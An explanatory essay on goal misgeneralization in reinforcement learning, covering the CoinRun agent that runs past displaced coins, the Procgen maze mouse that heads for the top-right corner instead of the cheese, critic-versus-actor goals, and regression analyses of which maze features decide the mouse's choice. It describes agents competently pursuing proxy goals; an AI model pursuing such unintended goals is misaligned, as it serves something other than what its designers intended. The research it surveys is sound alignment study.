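# Location-based proxy goals and the reference frames in which agents represent goals

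## What does it mean to pursue a place instead of an object?

An agent has a location-based proxy goal when its training rewarded it for reaching an object, but it learned to go to the place where the object was. The standard example is a mouse in a computer-generated maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to steer the mouse to a piece of cheese, which was in the top-right corner of every training maze. When they tested it on mazes with the cheese in random places, the mouse still went to the top-right corner, even when that meant walking past the cheese.

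The mouse had clearly learned to navigate mazes, but it is less clear what destination it had learned to seek. "The corner" could mean a particular square on the map, or wherever the mouse ends up by going up and to the right for as long as the walls allow. Both descriptions fit the training mazes equally well but predict different behaviour elsewhere. Distinguishing them requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and a little coordinate geometry.

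### The parts of the agent

At each step in reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and may collect a reward, which is a number the designer assigns to outcomes that training is meant to encourage. The mouse observes a small colour picture of the maze, can move up, down, left or right, and gets a reward only for reaching the cheese. The policy is the rule that turns an observation into a probability for each action. Here it is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

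The reward affects the mouse's behavior through those adjustments. It is not in the picture the network receives, and it has no further influence once training stops. What the mouse heads for then depends on the weights and the current picture.

Langosco and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, an actor-critic training method. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions. The critic is a second output that estimates how much future reward the agent will collect. Rewards were discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a reward a hundred steps away still counted for about 90% of an immediate one. During training, actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate become more likely, and worse ones become less likely. When the agent plays, the critic has no part in choosing actions. The actor and critic can therefore favour different things, as they did in a second game, CoinRun.

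The actor and critic share most of their network, which is a stack of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer passes small pattern detectors over the whole picture. Each detector produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values wherever its pattern occurs. The grid keeps the layout of the picture because the same detector is applied at every position. If the cheese is at the top left of the screen, a detector for cheese would produce high values at the top left of its channel. The network has no memory and receives one frame at a time, so it has no record of where the cheese was a moment ago.

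### A wrong goal and a lost skill

The intended goal is what the reward pays for, in this case reaching the cheese. A proxy goal is a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. The maze makes the overlap exact. Let $R$ be 1 when the mouse stands on the cheese's square and 0 otherwise, and let $R'$ be 1 when it stands in the top-right corner and 0 otherwise. In every training maze the cheese's square is the corner, so

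$$R(s) = R'(s) \quad \text{for every training situation } s.$$

The two rewards agree at every step of every run, so more training on such mazes gives no evidence for one over the other. Which one the network ends up pursuing depends on what the architecture and training method favour. Only a distinguishing level, where the two goals call for different behaviour, can reveal which one it pursues.

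The idea for the experiment came from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whom Langosco and colleagues credit for their version. *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019), a list of proposals from his research at OpenAI, suggested training an agent where several simple objectives would explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those objectives would lead to different behavior. He added a maze in a follow-up post in September 2019, which suggested training an agent on small mazes with a green arrow marking the end, then testing it on a larger maze with the arrow moved.

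Hubinger's sketch reverses the roles of object and place in the cheese maze. His designer wants the agent to reach the end of the maze, so an agent that runs to the arrow instead is pursuing a proxy. In the cheese maze, the designer wants the object, and the agent goes wrong by running to the place where it usually is. Nothing in either set of training mazes shows which goal is correct, so a "location proxy", a proxy goal of reaching a fixed region, is a proxy only relative to what somebody intended.

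Hubinger also distinguished two ways an agent could fail in the larger maze. It might be unable to navigate it, like a mouse stuck against a wall, which would be a loss of capability. Or it might navigate well but finish at the wrong target. The second kind of failure is now called goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing a goal other than the intended one in situations unlike training.

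Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner through a three-dimensional landscape. When they flipped the agent's observations upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed this partner around every obstacle and kept collecting penalties. The second failure did more damage because the agent's skills were intact.

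Langosco and colleagues tried to make "competent pursuit" precise. Take the path $\tau$ that an agent traces in a test level, and compare two explanations of it. On one, the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward function $R$; on the other, it comes from a "device" $d$, a policy with no goal behind it. Each explanation averages over its candidates, weighted by a prior $\eta$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

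Goal misgeneralization occurs when test reward is low and the agent's paths are, on average, more probable under a model of goal-directed agents than under a model of devices, or $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" tests this definition on paths constructed on a 20-by-20 grid, where the candidate goals were the accessible squares and the devices were fixed tables of responses to whatever lay in front. Paths that ran straight to the goal's old square after the goal had moved were classed as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. For paths that wandered at random until they struck a memorised route, the probability was 0.067. The definition therefore sorts clear cases correctly, at least when the paths are constructed for the test. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to choose a useful prior over goals and that the calculation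 quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The judgement that the maze mouse is goal-directed rests on observing where it goes.

Shah and colleagues define the term more broadly, so that it applies outside reinforcement learning and does not require the system to contain any internal representation of a goal. Their definition is stricter in requiring that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that a little tuning would make it perform well. By that standard, finding the corner of an unfamiliar maze is strong evidence that the mouse is capable, but it is not conclusive. A network trained with the cheese always in one place might never have learned to pick it out anywhere else, and behaviour in the ordinary test mazes cannot rule this out.

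### Four ways to specify a target

Suppose an agent in a maze is at (2,3) and the cheese is at (7,6), where $x$ is the number of squares east of the bottom-left corner and $y$ the number north. There are at least four ways to specify what the agent should head for.

An absolute place is a position on the map, such as (7,6). Its coordinates are allocentric, meaning they are fixed to the world and stay the same when the agent moves or turns.

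A world-aligned displacement is the offset from the agent to the target along the map's axes. Subtracting the agent's position gives it:

$$(d_x, d_y) = (7-2,\; 6-3) = (5,3),$$

or five squares east and three north. This offset changes as the agent moves, but turning on the spot leaves it alone.

An egocentric bearing says where the target lies relative to the agent's body: ahead or behind, left or right. Getting there takes a second operation, a rotation by the agent's heading. If $\theta$ is the heading, measured anticlockwise from east, then

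$$\text{ahead} = d_x\cos\theta + d_y\sin\theta, \qquad \text{left} = -d_x\sin\theta + d_y\cos\theta.$$

For an agent facing east, $\theta$ is zero and the cheese is 5 squares ahead and 3 to the left. For an agent facing north, $\theta$ is 90 degrees, which gives 3 ahead and −5 to the left, in other words 5 to the right. (Strictly, a bearing is only the angle, about 31 degrees to the left in the first case and 59 degrees to the right in the second; the two offsets carry the distance as well.)

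Finally, object identity specifies the target as "the cheese", wherever that is. It contains no coordinates.

| Target specified by | At (2,3), facing east | At (2,3), facing north | At (3,3), facing north |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute place | (7,6) | (7,6) | (7,6) |
| World-aligned displacement | 5 east, 3 north | 5 east, 3 north | 4 east, 3 north |
| Egocentric position | 5 ahead, 3 left | 3 ahead, 5 right | 3 ahead, 4 right |
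| Object identity | the cheese | the cheese | the cheese |

In this table, object identity describes what selects the target, while the other rows describe how an agent encodes the target's position. An agent whose goal is the cheese itself still has to encode the cheese's position, and it could use any of the three coordinate systems. An agent heading for a fixed corner might convert that corner into "ahead and to the left" before every step. Finding a map of the maze inside a network therefore would not by itself show that the network's goal is a place, because we need separate evidence for what selects the target and which frame encodes it.

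The agent's behaviour also depends on which numbers stay fixed. An agent that holds (7,6) fixed as its target will get there and stop. If it instead holds the displacement fixed, so that the target is always five squares east and three north of its current position, it never arrives, because the target moves whenever the agent does. The agent is then just following a direction. A proxy goal of this sort, such as moving right, has no end point and is called a directional proxy. If the agent holds an egocentric bearing fixed, always turning towards a point ahead and to its left, it will go round in circles in open space.

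In a side-scrolling video game, "right" is a direction on the screen, and because the screen does not rotate, it is also a fixed direction in the game's world. It is not a place, since a character can go right from anywhere. It is also not an egocentric bearing, because when the character turns to face the left edge of the screen, the right side of the screen is behind it, yet the player still presses the same button to go there.

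### What CoinRun and Maze put on the screen

Langosco and colleagues found these proxies in two games from Procgen, a set of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built at OpenAI to measure how well agents generalize, and described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). An algorithm generates each level, so an agent gains little by memorising a few routes. In every game, the agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel RGB image and chooses from the same 15 actions, though some may have no effect in a given game. The games differ in what the image covers.

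CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the far left and has to get past saws, enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the far right. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata et al., 2020), which studied a slightly different earlier version, describes the game as a side-scroller. The view also follows the player in OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark*, which has a `center_agent` option that determines whether the picture centres on the agent or shows the full level. The option is on by default, according to EnvPool's *Procgen* documentation page.

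In Maze, the picture shows the whole map. The mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. Cobbe and colleagues also made a harder "memory" variant that shows only a small patch around the mouse.

The same screen position therefore represents different things in the two games. In CoinRun the player stays near the middle of the screen, so an object's position on the screen gives its world-aligned displacement from the player. A single frame gives little information about how far the player has come through the level, unless a landmark such as the end wall is in view. Early in a level the coin is off screen, so even an agent that pursued only coins would have to run right before it could see one. In Maze, an object's position on the screen is its place on the map, and the network would have to compute the displacement from mouse to cheese from their two positions.

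Even in Maze, the coordinates of the "top-right corner" depend on the maze's size. In squares from the bottom-left, the corner is at (3,3) in the smallest maze and (25,25) in the largest, so the location proxy is a place relative to the maze's outer walls.

The mouse's heading also has no effect on how it moves. Pressing "up" moves it up the screen whichever way it last went, unlike the ship in CaveFlyer, another Procgen game, which rotates and then travels forward or backward along its own axis. For the mouse, "ahead" and "left" have no meaning apart from the axes of the map, so the ordinary maze can't distinguish an egocentric code from a world-aligned one, which would require an agent that can turn.

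## What did the CoinRun and maze agents learn?

The CoinRun agent learned to move right, and the maze agent learned to go to the top-right corner. Researchers tested the first claim fairly directly by letting the CoinRun agent walk through the wall at the end of the level, and it kept going. The original study has no equivalent test for the maze, so it is less certain that the maze agent's goal is a place rather than a direction.

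### Running past the coin

The only reward in CoinRun is 10 points for reaching the coin. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, a level ends when the player reaches the coin, dies by hitting an obstacle, or has taken 1,000 steps. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always beside the wall at the right end. They then tested the agents on new levels with the coin at a random reachable spot.

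The agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the end, but they generally ran past the coin, though they sometimes bumped into it on the way. In the version of their paper published at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning, Langosco and colleagues report consistent behaviour across ten training runs that differed only in their random choices. Shah and colleagues trained their own CoinRun agents and published videos in which the agent reaches the end without the coin and stays there until time runs out, earning zero reward. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) show a trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

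A coin in a random place often lies on the route to the end, so even an agent that couldn't see coins would collect many by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore computed how often a policy that treats the coin as invisible would reach the end without collecting it. This baseline is the failure rate to expect from an agent that the coin doesn't influence.

Their trained agents failed less often than this, even when every training level had the coin at the end. The paper reports the gap without explaining it. The natural reading is that the coin had some slight pull on the agent, but the way the paper counts failures allows another. Each test run ends with the coin, at the end of the level without the coin, or in a death or a dead end before either. So

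$$P(\text{end without coin}) = 1 - P(\text{coin}) - P(\text{dead or stuck}).$$

The failure rate falls if the agent collects more coins, but also if the agent dies or gets stuck more often.

In a cleaner comparison, Shah and colleagues took agents trained with the coin at the end and tested them with displaced coins, once with the coin visible and once with it invisible. The average reward over ten seeds and 1,000 episodes was nearly identical in both conditions. If the coin had attracted the agent, hiding it should have lowered the reward. This result is in some tension with the gap that Langosco and colleagues found, but the two groups used different training algorithms and networks, either of which could explain a small difference.

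Armstrong and colleagues provide a third measurement, in a paper that demonstrates their own proprietary remedy. Two of the five authors worked at the company Aligned AI. Their retrained standard agent collected the displaced coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude policy that chose at random among moving right, right and up, and right and down collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the 3.63 percentage point difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. That is plausible, but the crude policy lacks both this skill and any possible attraction to coins, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. They note that their score is quite different from the one in the original paper, and that one of that paper's authors confirmed the two groups had used different baselines. The absolute rates are therefore not comparable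 across the studies.

These results suggest to me that the coin had little influence on the agent, and possibly none. The 59% figure also shows that raw scores can mislead, since an agent that collects coins only by accident can still "succeed" in more than half of its levels.

### Can the network see the coin?

An agent might run past the coin because its policy gives the coin no weight, or because its network never detects the coin in the image. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found evidence for the second explanation while studying whether CoinRun agents could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. With methods that relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked for help only after it had made a mistake. They investigated why, and their results suggested that the internal state did not represent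 the coin at all.

Earlier results were less clear. The original experiments were announced in a forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), which also applied the tools from "Understanding RL Vision" to that study's published network. One learned feature appeared to detect coins when the coin was always at the end of the level. When coins were scattered through the level, they showed up in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and no feature detected them cleanly. jbkjr and Langosco call these results somewhat inconclusive.

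Jacob Hilton, the first author of "Understanding RL Vision", added two cautions in the comments. The network was trained on the original version of CoinRun, but the modified test levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, so the test differed from training more than it appeared to. The method also illustrates each feature with its most extreme examples, so most of a feature's pictures could include a coin even if coins have only a small effect on that feature. A detector that works only when the coin is in its usual surroundings would fit both the 2021 and the 2024 findings, but neither study shows that this is what happened.

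### A few displaced coins

The agent's goal was easy to change during training. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels, and found that randomising 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. Randomising more levels reduced it further. In a comment on the jbkjr and Langosco post, adamShimi read the graph as showing that 2% cut the failure rate to about a third.

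Surprisingly few displaced coins were needed. If these agents also trained on 100,000 levels, about 2,000 of those levels (2%) had a displaced coin. An agent that ran past every displaced coin would have missed at most about 2% of its training reward, and less in practice because it would have hit some of those coins by accident.

adamShimi also noticed that deaths and dead ends became more frequent as the share of displaced coins rose. He guessed that a few displaced coins might teach the network that it has to do something more complicated than go right, before it becomes competent at doing it. The paper doesn't take up the question.

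Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's distance from the end of the level. In one condition, the coin could appear 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along. With those positions equally likely, about two thirds of the training levels had the coin short of the end. The resulting agents collected coins anywhere in the level, including the left four fifths, where no coin had appeared in training. They had evidently learned to go for the coin itself, because an agent that had learned only to search the last fifth of the level would have missed most of the test coins.

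### The critic values the wall, the actor goes right

None of these results shows what the misgeneralizing agent was heading for, because "move right" and "go to the end wall" produce the same behavior in an ordinary level. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues examined the critic and then the actor.

The critic evaluated 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. On average, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference at any stage.

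They also computed attribution maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. As the paper acknowledges, this evidence is weaker than the image comparison, because the sign of an attribution is often hard to interpret and the coin might still have some importance for the estimate. But it fits what the critic had to learn. In training, the wall and the coin always came into view together, shortly before the reward, so the wall predicted reward as well as the coin did.

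The paper calls the critic's goal a location proxy. In CoinRun, this location must be a position beside a landmark, because a single frame doesn't reveal a map coordinate. The critic can recognise the wall, or other scenery that goes with the end of a level. One could equally call the wall an object that has replaced the coin as the goal.

To test the actor's goal, the researchers made the end wall permeable. If the actor's goal matched the critic's, the agent should have stopped at the wall or come back after passing through it. Instead, it kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. If those cases were independent, the true rate of stopping is below about 3% with 95% confidence. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the player was just left of the wall, but the actor kept moving right.

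The critic learned to value the wall as a proxy for the coin, and the actor's goal is to move right, which is a directional proxy for reaching the wall.

It may seem odd that an actor trained with the help of a critic should end up with a different goal. The reason it can happen is clearest from the training signal. In its simplest form, the signal for a move that takes the agent from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ is

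$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the move, $V$ is the critic's estimate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A positive $\delta$ makes the move more likely in future. Suppose the critic's estimate rises as the player nears the wall. Then steps to the right tend to get a positive signal, and the actor can learn "go right" without learning anything about walls. Past the wall the estimate would fall, the signal for another step right would turn negative, and further training would discourage it. But no training level had anything beyond the wall, and the weights no longer change at test time.

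A better critic would not necessarily fix this. Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor could misgeneralize even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation, because the actor is a separate function that generalizes in its own way.

The permeable-wall test rules out the wall, and any fixed place in front of it, as the actor's goal. It doesn't distinguish "move right" from "head for the rightmost point in view", since that point keeps moving away as the screen scrolls. The paper accepts that other goals might explain its agents' behaviour, but says it only needs to show that a plausible proxy exists.

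### The corner of the maze

The first version of the study, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), classified both CoinRun and the fixed-corner maze under "action space proxies", where the agent substitutes a simple pattern of movement for the true goal. The ICML version moved the maze into a new category, location proxies. By then, the permeable-wall experiment supported CoinRun's label, but the maze had no corresponding experiment.

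There is still a good argument that the mouse does more than press "up" and "right". The mazes are generated with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two squares, apart from backtracking. The route to the corner often goes left or down for a while, and a mouse that only went up and right would get stuck in a dead end. The trained mouse reaches the corner of unfamiliar mazes, so it must be choosing moves based on where they lead.

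Even so, the network may represent its goal as going as far up and to the right as possible, rather than as reaching a fixed place, the top-right corner. The two goals would differ only in a maze with an unusual shape, or one where the corner was no longer the furthest point.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues weakened the correlation between the cheese and the corner during training. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right of the maze, and varied the region's size from 1, the original fixed corner, to 16. They then tested each agent with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Test reward improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

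The paper calls this result somewhat surprising, since with any region larger than 1 the cheese is not always in the corner. A mouse that went straight to the corner square and stayed there would often miss the cheese even in training.

But a mouse could head for the upper right first and look for cheese once it was close, without going all the way to the corner. Training would barely penalise this. At a discount factor of 0.999, a 20-step detour reduces the discounted reward by about 2% ($0.999^{20} \approx 0.98$). In a fully random maze, the same mouse would find cheese that was near the corner or on its way there, and miss much of the rest. We can't distinguish this mixed strategy from a pure preference for the corner from test reward alone, so "still uses location as a proxy" may describe several different policies.

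### Is a corner simpler than cheese?

jbkjr and Langosco suggested that both agents had settled on the goal that was simpler in terms of actions: moving as far right as possible in CoinRun, and navigating to the top-right corner in the maze. adamShimi objected that the second is not obviously simple. Navigating to a corner seemed to him significantly more complex than always moving right. He granted that what matters is whether the corner is simpler than the cheese, but thought the size of the difference might matter too. Perhaps the smaller the difference, the fewer well-chosen examples it would take to correct the goal.

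He himself noticed that CoinRun fits this idea badly. "Move right" looks much simpler than "find the coin", but training with a few displaced coins was enough to correct the agent.

The region experiment, which Langosco and colleagues added after this exchange, makes adamShimi's suggestion look worse. The mouse has to find a route through the maze whichever goal it has, so aiming for the corner should save it little more than the work of locating the cheese. If the suggestion were right, the maze agent should have been easier to correct than the CoinRun agent, but its proxy survived a good deal of variation. The fairest comparison is with the CoinRun agents of Shah and colleagues, because both experiments spread the object out from its usual place. Spreading the coin over the last fifth of the level was enough to correct the CoinRun agents, whereas the maze agent needed the cheese spread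 over a large region. The two groups used different algorithms and networks, so this is suggestive at best, but it counts against treating "simpler" as an explanation until somebody says how to measure it.

The original study used one algorithm, proximal policy optimization, and one kind of network, small enough to train in about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. Shah and colleagues later trained a CoinRun agent with a different algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with a memory. Their agent still ran to the end, which is some evidence that the CoinRun result doesn't depend on the original choices. For mazes, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) found goal misgeneralization again in newly built grid worlds, using standard training on a fixed mix of levels. Its main example is a mouse whose cheese is usually in the top-left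 corner.

The effect of network size is still unknown. Koch and colleagues suggested that a larger network might be less prone to the failure when the true reward is hard to predict, because it could model that reward better. Their experiments did not test this, since they all used the same architecture and a yellow coin is not very hard to recognise.

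## When does the maze agent choose the corner over the cheese?

The maze agent trained with the cheese always in the same corner square ignores cheese elsewhere, but the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese placed anywhere in a larger region are harder to describe. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied network 5 (the number is the width of the training region in squares). They found that in some new mazes it walks to the cheese, and in others it passes the cheese and heads for the top-right corner. Its weights are the same in every maze, so apart from the random draw of each action, the choice must depend on something in the picture of the maze.

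To find out when the mouse chooses the corner over the cheese, Mini and colleagues looked at the decision square, where the paths to the two split. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square, and we can't tell from the mouse's route which it prefers. They ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 randomly chosen mazes, then discarded the mazes without a decision square and those with cheese in the training region. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

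This is better evidence of attraction than the CoinRun agent collecting displaced coins on its way, because the mouse has to leave the route to the corner to get the cheese. A mouse indifferent to cheese would rarely do that.

### Three distances

Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome from the layout of the maze, using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. Their main model uses three distances:

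$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.355 - 1.405\,C - 0.577\,S - 0.516\,E.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese, $C$ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, $S$ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and $E$ is the straight-line distance between those two points. The model correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of the mazes not used to fit it. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so using the three distances removes a bit more than a third of the errors.

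The researchers must have rescaled the distances in the formula, because if they were counted in squares, the first term would push $p$ below 1% with the cheese only five squares from the corner. If one unit is a standard deviation, the usual choice, moving the cheese one unit further from the corner lowers the mouse's chance of getting it in an average maze from about 79% to 49%. Mini and colleagues warn against reading much into the sizes of the coefficients and put more weight on their signs. All three are negative, so the mouse is less likely to get the cheese as any of the distances grows.

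The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9%. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) illustrate the effect with two mazes in an earlier forum post of the same name. In one, the mouse makes a four-square detour to pick up cheese on its way to the upper right. In the other, the cheese is further from the corner, and the mouse won't make a two-square detour.

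Some of this effect could be due to maze size, since cheese can only be far from the corner in a large maze. But the cheese's position matters much more than the mouse's own distance from the corner. Used alone, the distance from the decision square to the corner predicts the agent's choice slightly worse than always guessing "cheese".

Small mazes don't fill the 25 by 25 game grid, so the corner of the maze is not always at the same place on the screen. Mini and colleagues also tried predicting from the cheese's distance to the grid's bottom-left origin, which depends only on the cheese's position on the screen. This did no better than the constant guess (71.3%), while the cheese's distance to the maze's own corner reached 77.3% by itself. These results favour reading "near the corner" as near a place defined by the maze's walls rather than near a fixed patch of screen, although a single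 distance is a crude summary of screen position.

The discounting in training was far too weak to explain the effect of the second predictor, the number of steps to the cheese, although the effect looks like ordinary discounting. The corner gives no reward, so a mouse that maximised the true reward would go to the cheese every time.

Part of the effect could be accumulated error, because the mouse draws each action at random from its policy's probabilities and a longer route gives it more chances to stray. Mini and colleagues checked the effect more directly by comparing two mazes that matched on both straight-line distances but differed in the length of the route from the decision square to the cheese. The policy was far less likely to pursue the cheese when the route was longer. This comparison is only an illustration, but it agrees with the regression.

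### Why would straight-line distance matter?

Cheese just behind a wall might be two squares away in a straight line but thirty steps away through the corridors, and only the number of steps affects how soon the mouse gets its reward. The network receives a picture of the whole maze at every step, so straight-line distance doesn't limit its ability to detect the cheese the way it would for an animal that relies on sight or smell. If two routes have the same number of steps, the one with the longer straight-line distance is more direct, which should, if anything, make the cheese easier to reach.

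Alex Turner, who supervised the project, proposed looking for this effect before the work began. He based the idea on shard theory, a hypothesis that reward training builds several separate drives ("shards"), each most active in situations like those where it earned reward. In training, the mouse earned reward by moving towards cheese that was close by in the picture, so visual closeness might itself have come to trigger cheese-seeking. Mini and colleagues accordingly describe the pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated".

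The network's architecture suggests a more mundane explanation. Each convolutional layer passes information only a short distance across the image, and Turner, Mini and colleagues note that halfway through this network, a pixel in one corner has still influenced only the nearby part of each channel. So although the network receives the whole maze, it can relate neighbouring parts more easily than distant ones.

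Before choosing between these explanations, one should ask how solid the effect is. The candidate predictors overlap heavily, because cheese that is many steps away is usually also far away in a straight line. When predictors overlap, a regression can divide the credit between them almost arbitrarily, and can even give one of them the wrong sign. The usual measure of the problem is the variance inflation factor,

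$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1-R^2},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of a predictor's variation that the other predictors account for. Mini and colleagues treat values above 4 as a warning. Among the six distances that were individually predictive, the two between decision square and cheese scored just over 5. The straight-line distance from cheese to corner scored 108, largely because the list also included the distance from the cheese to the 5 by 5 corner region, which is nearly the same thing.

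They addressed this by checking which coefficients kept the same sign across many fits. They refitted the six-predictor model on 2,000 random splits of the data, and fitted further models on 200 random subsets of the predictors. They report that only the three distances in the formula above kept their signs throughout. The first model in the forum post had also included a fourth predictor, with a puzzling result: the mouse seemed more likely to choose cheese when the decision square was far from the corner region. A commenter had warned that correlated predictors can produce misleading signs, and the later analysis dropped this predictor as unstable.

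For straight-line distance from decision square to cheese, though, the paper reports coefficients with opposite signs, +0.523 in the table for the six-predictor model and −0.516 in the table for the three-predictor model. Either the first is missing a minus sign or the coefficient is not stable after all. In a reply under the forum post, the team also reported that this distance was not predictive in some regressions on a second set of 10,000 runs. Removing it from the final model lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about seven mazes in a validation set of roughly 1,050.

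Removing the number of steps makes even less difference, 0.5 points, but the edited mazes provide separate evidence that steps matter. Mini and colleagues say they are confident that steps influence the choice and more cautious about straight-line distance. That difference in confidence seems right, though even their cautious belief in an effect of straight-line distance is a little too strong.

### Networks trained on other regions

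The same three-distance model gives similar results when fitted to the networks for regions of size 3 to 15. The coefficients for cheese-to-corner distance and for steps are negative in all thirteen networks. So even the network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15 by 15 region was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was farther from the corner.

Straight-line distance to the cheese does worse. Its coefficient is negative in nine of the thirteen networks, positive in one and exactly zero in three, because the fitting method penalises large coefficients and sets the least useful ones to zero. The most negative coefficient is in network 5, the one the team had chosen to study. Each fit used only about 550 mazes, so some variation between networks is expected, but the effect may be partly peculiar to network 5.

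Mini and colleagues left out networks 1 and 2 because those networks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares. The geometry of the training regions probably explains this. In a 2 by 2 region, the cheese is either on the corner square or touching it, so a mouse on its way to the corner will usually run into it. In a 3 by 3 region, the cheese can sit on a side branch, so a mouse that went only to the corner would miss it more often. That modest change in training was apparently enough to make the network pursue cheese elsewhere in the maze. However, there is only one network per size, so the exact threshold could be an accident of a single training run.

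### Did network 5 learn the wrong goal?

In a comment on the forum post, Turner argues that network 5 learned several goals that are active in different situations, and that some of them would not have maximised reward on their own. The usual account of goal misgeneralization is that several goals earn full reward in training and the agent happens to learn the wrong one. Turner argues that this fits network 1, because going to the corner always earned reward in its training, but not network 5, because going to the corner often didn't. If training simply selected whatever earned the most reward, and the network's other tendencies only broke ties, network 5 would have learned "go to the cheese" instead of "go to the corner". The trained mouse would then always seek cheese, but it doesn't.

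Another commenter doubted that anybody holds the view Turner was attacking. The commenter argued that if training selected strictly for reward, it would produce a network that memorised all its training mazes, which nobody expects.

Turner's argument excludes the plain corner as the goal of network 5, but the network could still have a different single goal. For example, it could follow the rule "go to the cheese if it is in the top-right 5 by 5 squares, and otherwise go to the corner". This rule earns full reward in training, where the cheese is always in those squares, and misses cheese placed anywhere else. A mouse following it would be maximising a single unintended reward in both training and test, which is how Armstrong and colleagues formally describe goal misgeneralization.

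The mouse's behaviour counts against this rule, which predicts that the mouse always gets the cheese when it is inside the region and never when it is outside. The team's plots of success against the cheese's position do show perfect performance inside the region, but outside it the mouse still gets the cheese in most mazes, and its success declines with distance.

Perhaps the mouse has one goal, the cheese, and is just bad at pursuing it in unfamiliar places. This would explain why success falls with the number of steps. It would also make the outcome predictable from the layout, so the predictability that Mini and colleagues take as evidence of context-dependent goals fits both explanations. Too little training doesn't explain the failures, since the network learned to reach the cheese in practically every training maze.

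This reading fits poorly with how the mouse fails. A poor cheese-seeker should get lost, but this mouse often finds its way through an unfamiliar maze to the upper right. In one maze in the forum post, it stands three squares north of the cheese and leaves for the corner. The network also has channels that track the cheese's position around the maze, so an inability to see distant cheese doesn't explain the behavior well either.

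*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up from July 2023, examined the last convolutional layer of the same network, where many channels act as signals to move up, down, left or right. These channels point along the path to the cheese when it is inside the 5 by 5 region, but often point along the path to the corner when it is outside. The post describes the channels as "not robust" to unfamiliar mazes, which suggests a single goal pursued imperfectly, but its author agreed in the comments that shard theory also fits well. Since the channels switch from one coherent target to another, their behavior looks more like a change of target than a loss of skill.

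A single, more complicated goal might still fit the mouse's behavior. Suppose the mouse acts as if it values both cheese and being near the corner, and discounts delay more steeply than its training did. It would take the cheese when the detour was short and stayed close to the corner, and skip it otherwise. This fixed objective accounts for the two well-supported predictors, but not for the effect of straight-line distance to the cheese. The case for several competing drives over one compromise therefore depends heavily on the weakest of the three effects.

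Network 5's behaviour depends on the cheese and on where the cheese is, so "it learned the wrong goal" describes it poorly. Those two factors don't fully describe its behaviour either, because in some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. Turner, Mini and colleagues admit that they at first dismissed these cases as exceptions.

### Other cues that select a goal

Agents other than this maze network also show mixed behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) trained agents in a simple environment where an explicit instruction could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often could not explain the choice. They propose that subtle features of the environment act as an unintended instruction. On that view, the position of the cheese affects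 network 5 much as a command to seek the cheese or the corner would.

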